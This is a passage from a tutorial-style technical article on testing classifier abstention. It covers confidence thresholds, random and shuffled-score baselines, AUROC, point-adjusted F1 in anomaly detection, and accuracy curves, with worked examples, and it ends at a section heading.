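# Evaluating confidence-based abstention with random-score baselines and threshold sweeps

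## How a classifier abstains and how its abstention is tested

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It might sort images of handwriting into the numerals 0 to 9, or customer messages into "billing", "delivery" and "returns". An input is *related* if it belongs to one of the classes and *unrelated* if it belongs to none of them, such as a photograph of a shoe or a remark about the weather. A classifier will eventually receive unrelated inputs, and unless it can abstain, it will assign them to one of its classes too. Abstention is the usual remedy. The system computes a number meant to express the classifier's confidence, and when that number is too low, it gives no answer or passes the input to a person. Only a test on labelled inputs can show whether the number carries any real information.

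### Why a classifier answers everything

Most neural classifiers end in a function called the softmax. The network produces one raw number per class, the logit, and with ten classes the softmax turns the logit zₖ of class k into

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀)).

The ten probabilities are positive and add up to 1, and the classifier chooses the class with the largest. None of them stands for "none of these", so the ten numerals receive all the probability no matter how badly the input fits them. Normalization also discards the overall level of the logits. Adding 20 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so uniformly weak evidence can produce the same output as uniformly strong evidence.

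The exponential in the softmax makes this worse by turning small differences between logits into large differences in probability. A logit 2 above nine equal ones gives its class a probability of 0.45, and a logit 4 above them gives 0.86. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, use this to explain why an even spread of probability over the classes is uncommon for inputs unlike the training data.

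Their paper also contains the best-known illustration of how far a classifier's softmax probability can be from its chance of being right. The *maximum softmax probability* of an input is the largest softmax output, which is the probability the classifier gives to the class it picks. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small three-layer network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and tested it on images of random Gaussian noise. The maximum softmax probability averaged 91% on the noise and 86% on real digits that the network misread. A larger network, trained on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, averaged 77% on noise. These figures are from 2016 and should not be assumed to hold for current systems.

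### The confidence score and the threshold

A confidence score can be very inaccurate as a probability and still be useful for ranking inputs. If noise gets 91% and legible digits mostly get 99%, a cut-off at 95% separates the two quite well. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that scores were lower on average for unrelated and misclassified inputs than for correctly classified ones.

The system gives each input a *confidence score* and compares it with a *threshold*. If the score is at or above the threshold, the system answers. Otherwise it abstains, and the input counts as *flagged*. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) writes this as a pair of functions (f, g), where f is the ordinary classifier and g is 1 when the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. When g is 0, the output is "don't know". Only the order of the scores matters. Because scores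 here are never negative, squaring all of them and the threshold leaves the same inputs flagged.

The score can also come from something other than the softmax. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the maximum softmax probability, which they call softmax response, with a score based on dropout. For the dropout score, they ran the network several times with randomly chosen units switched off, and assigned lower confidence the more the output for the winning class varied. The choice of score made little difference on two small image datasets, but on ImageNet, which is much larger, the softmax score did much better. When the threshold was set so that the system answered 60% of the inputs, 10% of its answers were wrong with the softmax score and more than 20% with the dropout score. The share of inputs that a system answers is its *coverage*, the share on which it abstains is its *abstention rate*,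 and the error rate among its answers is its *selective risk*.

### Where the reject option comes from

Abstention predates deep networks. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, count two papers by Chow, from 1957 and 1970, among the earliest studies. The second, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, describes the best possible rejection rule for a pattern recogniser and relates its error rate to its rejection rate. The rule rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. It assumes that the true probabilities are available.

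El-Yaniv and Wiener named the subject selective classification and asked how much coverage a classifier must give up to reduce risk by a given amount. Their best strategy for making no errors keeps every candidate rule that fits the training data perfectly and abstains wherever those rules disagree, rather than thresholding a score. The strategy requires noise-free data and a perfect rule among the candidates, and for some infinite families of rules, including linear classifiers, it sometimes has to abstain on every input. Geifman and El-Yaniv later took a more practical approach, thresholding a confidence score from a trained deep network.

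These definitions of risk and coverage assume that inputs come from the same distribution as the training sample. Under that assumption, abstention is designed for hard inputs, such as a 4 that might be a 9, and not for unrelated ones, such as a shoe. Unrelated inputs come from a different distribution, and the field that tries to detect them is called out-of-distribution detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting such inputs and predicting errors as related problems, and proposed the same simple score for both.

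Research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their operators intend, sets a stricter aim for abstention. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) calls the abstention problem inductive ambiguity identification and illustrates it with an old parable. An army network learns to tell Soviet tanks from American ones with suspicious ease, because all the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. Ideally, the classifier would request help when shown an American tank in sunshine, which is a related input. A network that has learned brightness will instead misclassify the tank with high confidence, and no threshold on that confidence will catch the mistake.

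In the "Knows What It Knows" approach, which Taylor and colleagues discuss, the learner outputs a special symbol for "ambiguous" when its remaining plausible hypotheses disagree substantially. This resembles the strategy of El-Yaniv and Wiener. Efficient versions exist only for simple families of hypotheses, and the guarantee holds only if the set contains a correct hypothesis. In the post *Open-Category Classification*, Turner notes that a two-class classifier divides the whole space of possible inputs in two, and each part extends far beyond the training data. Turner proposes a training penalty on the volume that the known classes occupy, so that "I don't know" becomes the default answer for most of the space. The post reports no experiment.

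With language models, abstention has spread to tasks that have no list of classes. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) defines it as refusing to answer a query. Work from 2026 includes factual question answering in which "I don't know" is an allowed reply, as in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), and questions put to models that can search, as in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026). It can be hard to tell whether a model has abstained, since it may hedge in many ways, so *Over-Searching* and *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) both use a second language model to judge this. The score is often the confidence the model states in words, which can be very coarse. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), models rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on questions about images and documents,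 and a rule that abstained at the lowest rating caught only 14 of 253 unanswerable items. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instructed models to answer if their confidence was above a stated percentage and otherwise to pass the question to another model. With a prompt that suited GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%, and it needed different wording to abstain reliably.

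### Three things a low score may mean

A system that answers questions about French history might give low scores to three questions for different reasons. "How do I reset my router?" is unrelated to French history. A question about the date of an obscure treaty is related, but the system's answer is probably wrong. "In which year did Napoleon conquer Australia?" is on topic and clear but has no answer. The system abstains in all three cases, and the reason can't be identified from the score alone.

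The labels a test needs depend on what the score is meant to detect. To test whether a score detects unrelated inputs, each test input must be labeled as belonging to one of the classes or to none of them. Adding a class can change these labels. Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained unrelated inputs by borrowing images from other collections and by leaving classes out of training. For example, they trained a text classifier on 15 of 20 newsgroups and used the remaining five as the unrelated ones.

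Labels for wrong answers depend on the classifier. Someone has to run it, compare its answers with the correct ones and mark each input as right or wrong, and a different classifier on the same test set will get different marks. Whether a question has an answer depends on neither the class list nor the classifier, only on the question and any text supplied with it. So a person must judge it, or the makers of the test must build it in. Wen and colleagues describe one data set, MuSiQue, whose makers turned questions into unanswerable ones by removing the paragraphs that supported the answer. (Their survey adds a further ground for abstaining, that an answer would conflict with human values. A confident model may have to refuse on that ground, so a low score is no guide to it.)

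According to *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026), existing methods for language models do not distinguish a faulty question from a gap in the model's own knowledge. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) separates the two by sorting questions into those that are answerable and answered correctly, answerable and answered wrongly, or unanswerable. It reports that, in five models of between 2 and 14 billion parameters, telling answerable from unanswerable questions takes a different signal from the one that tracks correctness. Models of that size are small by current standards, so the finding may not extend to the largest ones, but the case for separate labels doesn't depend on it.

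Hendrycks and Gimpel are unclear about which images make up the related side of their comparison. They describe it in one place as the correctly classified test images and in another as all the test images. The choice affects the results because misclassified related inputs tend to have low scores, which makes unrelated inputs harder to pick out.

### Counting the flags

Suppose a test set has 1,000 inputs, 700 related and 300 unrelated. When the classifier has to answer every input, it gets 560 of the related ones right. The detector, which combines the score with a chosen threshold, flags 240 of the unrelated inputs and 70 of the related ones.

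| | Flagged | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Related | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

The unrelated inputs are the positive class, the thing to be found, and they make up an *unrelated share* of 0.30. Four rates follow from the table:

- *Recall*, the share of unrelated inputs that the detector flags, is 240/300 = 0.80.
- The *false alarm rate*, the share of related inputs that it flags, is 70/700 = 0.10.
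- *Precision*, the share of flagged inputs that really are unrelated, is 240/310 = 0.774.
- The abstention rate is 310/1,000 = 0.31, which leaves a coverage of 0.69.

The same flags can also be scored on how well they identify the classifier's wrong answers on related inputs. The classifier gets 140 of these inputs wrong. The detector flags 70 related inputs, of which the classifier would have got 28 right and 42 wrong, so recall is 42/140 = 0.30 and precision is 42/70 = 0.60. This recall is much lower than for unrelated inputs, of which the detector flags four in five.

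The same metric name can mean different things in different papers. The "abstention recall" in the survey by Wen and colleagues counts two kinds of misses: wrong answers to answerable questions, and any answers to questions that called for abstention. The table above has 140 − 42 = 98 misses of the first kind and 60 of the second, so abstention recall is 240/(98 + 60 + 240) = 0.60. Someone comparing this with the 0.80 would think the two figures came from different detectors.

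### From one threshold to all of them

Together, these rates at a single threshold describe an *operating point*. Raising the threshold can only add flagged inputs of either kind, so recall and the false alarm rate each rise or stay the same. A *threshold sweep* computes the rates at every possible threshold and plots them. The plot of recall against the false alarm rate is called the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen unrelated input has a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen related one, with ties counting half.

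For example, three unrelated inputs might have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and three related inputs might have scores of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. The unrelated input has the lower score in seven of the nine pairs of one unrelated and one related input, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

The area under the precision-recall curve is the AUPR. It is usually estimated by *average precision*, which is the mean of the precisions measured at each unrelated input when the inputs are ranked from least to most confident. For the six inputs, these precisions are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, and their mean is 0.81. If the related inputs are the positive class and the ranking starts from the most confident, average precision becomes 0.87, while the AUROC is still 0.78. An AUPR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which class was positive. An AUROC is easier to interpret because a random score has an expected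 AUROC of 0.5 whatever the mix of inputs.

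## What a random-score classifier is and what it controls for

A random-score classifier is an abstaining system whose confidence score is independent of the input. For each input, it draws a score from a fixed distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and compares it with the threshold as usual. The underlying classifier and the answers it would give stay the same, and only the decision to withhold an answer becomes random.

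The error rates follow from that independence. With uniform scores and a threshold t, an input falls below the threshold with probability t, whether it is related or unrelated. So, on average,

recall = P(score < t | unrelated) = P(score < t | related) = false alarm rate = t.

The abstention rate a, measured over both groups together, is then also t, so a random score that abstains on a fraction a of all inputs abstains on a fraction a of each group.

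In the test set of 1,000 inputs described earlier, the detector abstained on 31%, flagging 240 of the 300 unrelated inputs and 70 of the 700 related ones. A random score with the same abstention rate would flag, on average, 93 unrelated inputs and 217 related ones. Its precision would be 93/310, or 0.30, the same as the share of unrelated inputs in the test set.

Plotting recall against the false alarm rate for every t gives a straight diagonal, so the AUROC is 0.5. Comparing pairs of inputs gives the same value, because the scores of an unrelated input and a related one are independent draws from the same distribution, and each is equally likely to be lower. A distribution with a different shape, such as a bell curve, would change which threshold produces a given abstention rate, but recall would still equal the false alarm rate. These results are averages over many draws, so a single draw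 on a finite test set will only approximate them.

### Coin flips, constant rules and shuffled scores

A coin-flip labeller flags each input with a fixed probability and assigns no score. Its error rates match those of a random score at the same abstention rate, but it has only one operating point, so it has no threshold to sweep. With a random score, as with a real detector, an input flagged at a threshold of 0.3 is still flagged at 0.5. If the coin were flipped again at each threshold, an input flagged at 0.3 might not be flagged at 0.5.

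A majority-class rule treats every input as the more common kind. If 700 of 1,000 inputs are related, the rule never abstains, so it is right on 70% of inputs and identifies none of the unrelated ones. It involves no chance, but it requires knowing which group is larger. As a score, it gives every input the same value, so every pair of inputs is tied and the AUROC is again 0.5.

The shuffled-score control randomly reassigns the detector's own 1,000 scores among the inputs. This removes any link between score and input. Because the scores themselves don't change, the same number fall below any given threshold, so the control abstains exactly as often as the detector at every threshold.

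Shuffling the detector's own scores gives a better control than drawing uniform random ones when a plot has the raw threshold on the horizontal axis. Real confidences tend to cluster near 1, and uniform random scores do not. Suppose the detector's threshold is 0.90, and 31% of its scores lie below it. Uniform random scores flag 90% of the inputs at that threshold, so their recall is 0.90, against 0.80 for the detector. On a plot of recall against the threshold, the random line would be above the detector's, but only because the random scores also flag 90% of the related inputs, where the detector flags 10%. The shuffled scores flag exactly 310 inputs at 0.90, the same number as the detector, so their average recall of 0.31 can be fairly compared with the detector's 0.80.

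If the horizontal axis is the abstention rate, uniform and shuffled scores work equally well unless the original scores contain ties. A language model that rates its confidence from 1 to 5 produces many ties, so it has only a few possible operating points. Shuffling its scores preserves those points, whereas uniform scores create hundreds that the real system could never use.

The right group to shuffle depends on what the score is supposed to detect. A test of whether it finds wrong answers among the 700 related inputs should shuffle scores only within that group. The detector flags 10% of these inputs, so a shuffled score would catch on average 14 of the 140 wrong answers, while the detector caught 42. Shuffling across all 1,000 inputs would raise the flag rate among the related ones to 31%, and the comparison would mix two different tasks.

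### The argument for the comparison

A score can help a system abstain on unrelated inputs only if its distribution differs between unrelated and related inputs. If the two distributions are identical, every threshold flags the same share of both groups, so abstaining is no better than discarding inputs at random.

It is easier to forget that a test produces some result even for a score with no such dependence. The result depends on the mix of inputs, the metric and the rule for choosing the threshold. Take F1, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

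F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The detector in the example has an F1 of 0.79. Flagging every input in the same data would give an F1 of 0.46, since recall would be 1 and precision 0.30. If 80% of the inputs were unrelated, flagging everything would give 0.89. Whether an F1 of 0.79 is better than flagging everything therefore depends on the share of unrelated inputs in the test set.

A result supports a claim only if it would be less likely were the claim false. If an uninformative score reaches 0.9 on the same data with the same metric and threshold rule, a detector's 0.9 is no evidence that its score is informative. Only the amount by which the detector outperforms the uninformative score is evidence of signal.

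Finding no excess over the random baseline is weaker evidence that a detector's score is uninformative than finding an excess is that it's informative, because the metric may be too coarse to register a good score. Equal excesses under different metrics also don't mean equal amounts of information, because a random score sets the zero point but the units still depend on the metric.

For a plain AUROC on thousands of separate inputs, the chance level is known by formula to be 0.5, so running a random score only serves to check the code.

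The formula no longer helps once someone alters the metric. The clearest examples come from time-series anomaly detection, the search for faults in streams of measurements, where a metric called VUS-ROC adapts the AUROC to give partial credit near the edges of each fault. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) ran random scores on 250 series and found a median VUS-ROC of 0.60, while the plain AUROC had a median of 0.50. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that random predictions averaged a VUS-ROC of 0.49 on its synthetic data. The chance level of this metric evidently varies with the data, so the easiest way to find it is to run random scores on the data being used.

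Choosing the threshold after seeing the results also raises the chance level. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, random predictions had an average F1 of 0.123, and 0.216 with the best threshold for each series. In a small sample, a single random draw can also stray from its expected value, which a formula for the average doesn't show. Liu and Paparrizos (2024), in *The Elephant in the Room*, report an AUROC of 0.56 for a random score on one synthetic example.

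### How point adjustment rewards random flags

In time-series anomaly detection, each time step is an input, and anomalous steps take the place of unrelated inputs. The detector usually gives each step an *anomaly score* and flags the step if the score is above a threshold. A high anomaly score therefore corresponds to a low confidence score.

Anomalies tend to last. A broken pump may produce hundreds of consecutive anomalous readings, and a detector that first flags the fault halfway through will have missed half of them. Xu and colleagues introduced *point adjustment* in 2018 to address this. If the detector flags at least one step in an anomalous segment, the evaluation counts every step in that segment as detected. They reasoned that one alert is enough for an operator to act. The evaluation still counts false alarms step by step.

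Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, showed how much a random score gains from this adjustment. For example, a series of 10,000 steps might contain ten anomalous segments of 100 steps each. If a random score flags 5% of all steps, then without adjustment it finds about 50 anomalous steps and raises about 450 false alarms. Recall is 0.05, precision is 0.10 and F1 is 0.07.

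With adjustment, the random score misses a segment only if it flags none of its 100 steps. The probability of that is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so adjusted recall is 0.994. The 450 false alarms remain, but about 994 steps now count as correct detections. Precision therefore rises to 994/1,444, or about 0.69, and F1 to about 0.81, even though the score contains no more information than before.

For segments of L steps, an anomalous share γ and a flagged share a, the average adjusted recall and the corresponding precision are

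R = 1 − (1 − a)ᴸ and P = γR / (γR + (1 − γ)a).

Kim and colleagues' main text gives a single-segment recall formula with an extra factor of 1/γ, but the formula in their appendix, which allows several segments, reduces to the version here. Longer segments raise the random score's F1 because flagging fewer steps still hits almost every segment. With segments of 1,000 steps and only 0.5% of steps flagged, recall stays at 0.993, precision rises to 0.96 and F1 to 0.97. Segments in the benchmark datasets that Kim and colleagues discuss generally last 100 to 5,000 steps.

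The fault in point adjustment is that it groups steps when counting hits but not when counting false alarms. If the 9,000 normal steps were also grouped into blocks of 100, and one flag were enough to count a whole block as a false alarm, the random score would flag 99.4% of the normal blocks too. Recall would again equal the false alarm rate, and precision would fall back to 0.10.

### Random scores against published detectors

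Kim and colleagues tested the effect on five widely used datasets. SWaT and WADI contain readings from scaled-down water treatment and water distribution systems, with 51 and 123 input channels respectively. MSL and SMAP contain NASA spacecraft data, and SMD contains data from 28 server machines. The researchers included seven published detectors in the comparison. They used the best figures from the original papers and official reproductions, and ran the methods themselves where no figures were available.

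Their random score was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and its results are averages over five runs. Every method, including the random score, used the threshold that gave it the best F1. For each dataset, the table compares the random score's result with the highest result from any of the seven detectors. It also includes an untrained neural network.

| Dataset | Anomalous share | Adjusted F1: random score | Adjusted F1: best published | Plain F1: random score | Plain F1: untrained network | Plain F1: best published |
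|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 12.3% | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 | 0.789 | 0.810 |
| WADI | 5.8% | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 | 0.331 | 0.570 |
| MSL | 10.5% | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 | 0.236 | 0.217 |
| SMAP | 12.8% | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 | 0.229 | 0.333 |
| SMD | 4.2% | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 | 0.466 | 0.529 |

With point adjustment, the random score beat all seven detectors on four of the five datasets. On MSL the margin over the best detector was only 0.004. On WADI the margin was large, and six of the seven detectors had an adjusted F1 of about 0.5 or less. The exception was SMD. The recall formula suggests this is because SMD's anomalous segments average only 90 steps, against hundreds or thousands in the other datasets, and its anomalies are rarer. Four of the seven detectors still did worse than the random score on SMD.

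For a score without information, the best threshold on average flags everything, which gives a plain F1 of 2γ/(1 + γ). The random score's measured plain F1 is within 0.004 of that value on all five datasets. Some published detectors are no further from it. On SMAP, OmniAnomaly had a plain F1 of 0.227, the same as the random score, and an adjusted F1 of 0.805. The adjusted figure alone would make it look capable, although its plain F1 is no better than chance.

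Kim and colleagues also checked whether adjusted and plain F1 rank methods similarly, using their own baselines and the published methods whose papers reported both scores. The Kendall rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.07 on SWaT and 0.43 on WADI. With so few methods, neither value is precise, but they give little reason to trust a ranking by adjusted F1.

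The untrained network is a different kind of baseline because its score depends on the input. Kim and colleagues used a simple encoder-decoder, a network meant to reconstruct its input, and left its weights at their random initial values. Its anomaly score was the reconstruction error. Small random weights make the output nearly zero, so the error is roughly the size of the input, and sensor readings that suddenly jump get high scores. Using the size of the readings directly, without a network, gave similar plain F1 values of 0.781 on SWaT and 0.353 on WADI.

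Most of the published detectors failed to beat these two baselines on plain F1. Kim and colleagues write that one detector, GDN, beat them consistently on all datasets, but in their own results its F1 on MSL is 0.217, below both the untrained network and the raw readings. A random score shows what the metric awards to a detector that ignores its input, while an untrained network shows how much of a detector's performance requires training. A detector can easily beat a random score without having learned anything useful, which is a limitation of random baselines in general.

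Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make a similar argument and propose further simple baselines. One flags any reading outside the range of the training data, and another measures the distance to the nearest normal example. They report that their simple methods match or outperform the leading deep networks.

As a partial remedy for point adjustment, Kim and colleagues suggested crediting a whole segment only if the detector flags more than K% of it. With K at 20, the random score that flags 5% of steps almost never qualifies, since it flags about five steps in a segment of 100. It could qualify by flagging more than a quarter of all steps, but the false alarms would then limit its F1 to a little over 0.4 in the worked example. On SWaT, they averaged F1 over all values of K from 0 to 100 and got 0.88 for a trained encoder-decoder and 0.41 for the random score.

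### Later tests with random, genuine and oracle detectors

Researchers have since used random scores to test many other metrics. Liu and Paparrizos compared ten of them on synthetic examples. An *oracle*, a prediction identical to the true labels, got 1.00 on every metric. They also tried a continuous random score and a set of random yes-or-no labels. Adjusted F1 was 0.73 for the continuous score and 0.15 for the labels, probably because the best threshold for a continuous score can flag very few steps, whereas the labels come with a fixed number of flags. PATE, a metric that weights detections by their closeness to an anomaly, had the opposite weakness, with 0.06 for the continuous score and 0.34 for the labels. Testing only one kind of random prediction would have missed one of these faults.

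In a larger comparison with 32 real detectors, the continuous random score ranked 26th under adjusted F1. If rank 1 is the best, it beat only a few of them. This effect is much weaker than the one Kim and colleagues found, so the size of the distortion depends on the data and on which detectors are compared.

Yang and colleagues asked more directly whether a metric can tell a genuine detector from a random one. They generated series with anomalous shares between 5% and 20% and scored three forecasting models, which treat large forecast errors as anomalies. Against these they set uniform random scores, random alarms in clusters and independent coin flips. Some of their average results were:

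| Metric | Genuine detectors | Random predictions | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.717 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Affiliation F1 | 0.853 | 0.675 | 1.000 |
| Point-adjusted F1 | 0.702 | 0.664 | 0.784 |
| NAB score | 0.646 | 0.491 | 0.611 |

The separation is an AUROC, the probability that a genuine detector gets a higher value than a random one. Affiliation F1, which rewards predictions for being close in time to an anomaly, gives random predictions as much as 0.675. The genuine detectors always scored higher, so a high chance level does not mislead a reader who knows about it. Point adjustment is worse because the scores of genuine and random detectors overlap. The NAB score, which rewards early detection, separated the two groups least well and barely rose as Yang and colleagues improved the predictions step by step.

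The random predictions in this experiment used only one outside fact, the true anomalous share p, which set their alarm rate. This rate largely explains the score of 0.664. If random alarms at rate p hit every anomalous segment, the adjusted precision is 1/(2 − p) and F1 is 2/(3 − p), which is between 0.68 and 0.71 for these data. Kim and colleagues instead used the best threshold for the random score, which gave far fewer alarms, and got F1 values above 0.9 on four of their five datasets.

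Yang and colleagues also ran an "oracle attack", in which a program that knew the true labels repeatedly changed its predictions to increase a metric, with alarms on at most 10% of the steps. On several metrics, it scored close to the genuine detectors. The attack tests how easily someone could inflate a metric on purpose, while an ordinary oracle only checks that perfect predictions get a perfect result.

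Such tests cover only the examples that somebody thought to try. Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* and use proofs instead. They define nine properties that a good metric should have. One, for example, is that a second, redundant alarm within the same anomaly must lower the result. None of the 37 existing metrics they analysed has all nine properties, though not everyone will want all nine. The proofs hold for any data, but they cover only metrics computed from yes-or-no predictions. A random score is therefore still a useful check for the AUROC and other metrics computed directly from scores.

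Lyu's single-author 2026 preprint examines the metrics that researchers adopted to replace point adjustment. Its main criterion is whether an uninformative score reaches 90% of the best result from six real detectors. The replacements work by that standard, since a single random attempt reached the threshold on only 11% of the 250 series for affiliation F1, 4% to 5% for metrics in the ROC family, and at most 2% for most metrics based on precision and recall.

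Reporting only the best of 41 random attempts raised the shares to 98% for affiliation F1 and to between 60% and 64% for the ROC family, but they stayed at 14% or below for most of the precision-recall metrics. Each series contains a single anomalous segment, so the AUROC of a random score varies widely from one attempt to the next. Repeated attempts raised the shares only a little on the SMD benchmark, where the real detectors were strong, while on the NAB benchmark they raised them even for some of the precision-recall metrics.

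The 41 attempts included scores other than independent random numbers. For the ROC metrics, the most effective uninformative score was a random walk. It drifts smoothly from one step to the next, so a run of high values can cover a whole anomalous segment by luck. Shuffling a detector's scores destroys any smoothness they had, so a fairer control for sequences would shift the scores along the series by a random distance and keep their order. Shuffling doesn't cause this problem when the test inputs are separate and in no particular order.

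A constant score revealed another fault, this time in range-AUC-PR, a variant of the area under the precision-recall curve. The best of the 41 attempts had a median of 0.51 on this metric, the same as the best real detector, and the constant score was the most effective of those attempts. Independent random scores had a median chance level of only 0.01, so they would not have revealed the fault.

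## Accuracy as the threshold moves

The first plot people tend to draw for an abstaining classifier shows its accuracy at every possible threshold. A detector's curve on this plot means little without the line for a random score. The position of that line depends on which of three quantities commonly called accuracy is on the vertical axis.

### Three curves with one name

*Detection accuracy* is the share of all inputs that the detector sorts correctly, by flagging unrelated inputs and letting related ones through. In the test set of 1,000 inputs, the detector flags 240 of the 300 unrelated inputs and lets through 630 of the 700 related ones, so its detection accuracy is 0.87. Detection accuracy does not depend on whether the classifier then answers those 630 correctly.

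*System accuracy* is the share of all inputs that the system either answers correctly or correctly flags as unrelated. Without abstention, the classifier answers 560 inputs correctly. The detector withholds 28 of those answers, leaving 532. It also correctly flags 240 unrelated inputs, which brings the total to 772 of 1,000 inputs, or 0.772.

*Selective accuracy* is the share of answered inputs that the system answers correctly, here 532/690, or 0.771. The 60 unrelated inputs that the system answers all count as wrong. The last two figures are almost equal by coincidence.

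A random score with abstention rate a flags on average that same fraction of every group of inputs, which gives three random lines:

- detection accuracy: 0.30a + 0.70(1 − a) = 0.70 − 0.40a
- system accuracy: 0.30a + 0.56(1 − a) = 0.56 − 0.26a
- selective accuracy: 0.56(1 − a)/(1 − a) = 0.56

| | Random score at a = 0.31 | Detector at a = 0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection accuracy | 0.576 | 0.870 |
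| System accuracy | 0.479 | 0.772 |
| Selective accuracy | 0.560 | 0.771 |

For other test sets, let u be the share of inputs that are unrelated and c the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right when it never abstains. The random lines are then (1 − u) − (1 − 2u)a for detection accuracy, c + (u − c)a for system accuracy, and the constant c for selective accuracy.

The detector's lead over the random line also depends on the mix of inputs. For detection accuracy, a little algebra gives

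lead = 2u(1 − u) × (recall − false alarm rate).

With a recall of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.10, the lead is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.294, which matches the table. If only 2% of the inputs were unrelated, the same detector's lead would be only 0.027. A narrow gap on this plot can therefore mean that unrelated inputs are rare, and it is little evidence about the detector unless the share of unrelated inputs is known.

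System accuracy does not count the 42 flagged inputs that were related but would have received a wrong answer. A reader who considers withholding a wrong answer as good as flagging an unrelated input could add them, which gives 0.814. Changing the scoring rule also changes the random line, which becomes 0.56 − 0.12a.

### A rising curve with no information in it

All three random lines are flat or falling in this test set, so it is tempting to read any rise as a sign that the score works. A different mix shows why that is a mistake. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 inputs are unrelated and 400 are related, and the classifier gets 320 of the related ones right. The system accuracy of a random score is now

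0.60a + 0.32(1 − a) = 0.32 + 0.28a.

With a random score, accuracy rises steadily from 0.32, when the system answers everything, to 0.60, when it answers nothing, even though the score identifies unrelated inputs only by chance. Abstaining is the right response to 60% of the inputs and answering succeeds on only 32%, so replacing answers with abstentions raises accuracy on average. Detection accuracy also rises, from 0.40 to 0.60.

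Whether the random line rises or falls depends only on the share of unrelated inputs and on the classifier. The line for system accuracy rises whenever unrelated inputs outnumber the inputs that the classifier gets right, and the line for detection accuracy rises whenever more than half of the inputs are unrelated. It is easy to build a test set with that many unrelated inputs by accident, for instance by adding a large borrowed image collection to a small set of related images.

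A detector with the same recall and false alarm rate as before would flag 480 unrelated and 40 related inputs in the new mix. If the classifier would have got 16 of those 40 related inputs right, the same proportion as before, system accuracy is (304 + 480)/1,000, or 0.784, at an abstention rate of 0.52. A random score gets 0.466 at that rate. The difference of 0.318 shows that the detector is clearly informative. Random abstention would have produced the rest of the rise from 0.32.

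Selective accuracy doesn't have this problem, because its random-score baseline is flat in every mix. If accuracy rises well above its starting value as the threshold increases, the confidence score contains some information. The curve is less reliable at the highest thresholds, where few inputs are answered and chance can change accuracy a lot.

### How to read the curve

Two systems, or a system and its random control, are comparable only at the same abstention rate. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* illustrates this with two imaginary language models. The first answers 5% of the questions and is right on 99% of those, while the second answers 80% and is right on 90%. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the second, but it gives right answers to only 4.95%, against 72%. Neither comparison shows which model is better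 at choosing when to abstain. The second model might also be right 99% of the time if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident. Withholding answers at random would also reduce the share of questions answered wrongly, without improving any decision about when to abstain.

The peak of a system accuracy curve needs a different comparison, with the two ends. Every score gives the same value at the ends, since never abstaining gives c and always abstaining gives u. In the first mix these are 0.56 and 0.30, and the detector's 0.772 is well above both. In the second mix, a detector that peaked at 0.61 would look like a great improvement on 0.32, but switching the classifier off and flagging everything already gives 0.60. (The highest point on a measured curve is also somewhat flattering, because chance helps to decide where it falls.)

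A detector's score can beat a random score and still give lower system accuracy than never abstaining. Suppose 20 of 1,000 inputs are unrelated, and the classifier gets 784 of the other 980 right. The usual detector flags 16 of the unrelated inputs and 98 related ones, 39 of which the classifier would have got right. System accuracy falls from 0.784 to 0.761. A random score with the same abstention rate would lower it to 0.697, so the detector's score contains information. But at this threshold, the system would be more accurate if it answered everything. A different threshold, or different weights for the two kinds of mistake, could change that result.

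The shape of the curve is also evidence of whether the score is informative. As the threshold passes each input, system accuracy rises by 1/1,000 if the input is unrelated, falls by 1/1,000 if the classifier would have got it right, and otherwise stays the same. With a random score, gains and losses come in constant proportions on average, so the average curve is a straight line. With an informative score, more of the gains come early. In the first mix, the detector's first 310 flags bring 240 gains and 28 losses, while the remaining 690 inputs would bring only 60 gains and 532 losses. The curve therefore rises above the straight line between its ends, and the gap between them is the detector's lead over a random score.

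This test works only with the abstention rate on the horizontal axis. On a plot against the raw threshold, even shuffled scores can produce a bulge. If half of a detector's scores in the second mix were below 0.1, its shuffled scores would have a system accuracy of 0.46 at that threshold, while a straight line across the threshold axis would be at 0.348 there. The difference comes entirely from the spacing of the scores.

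### Risk against coverage

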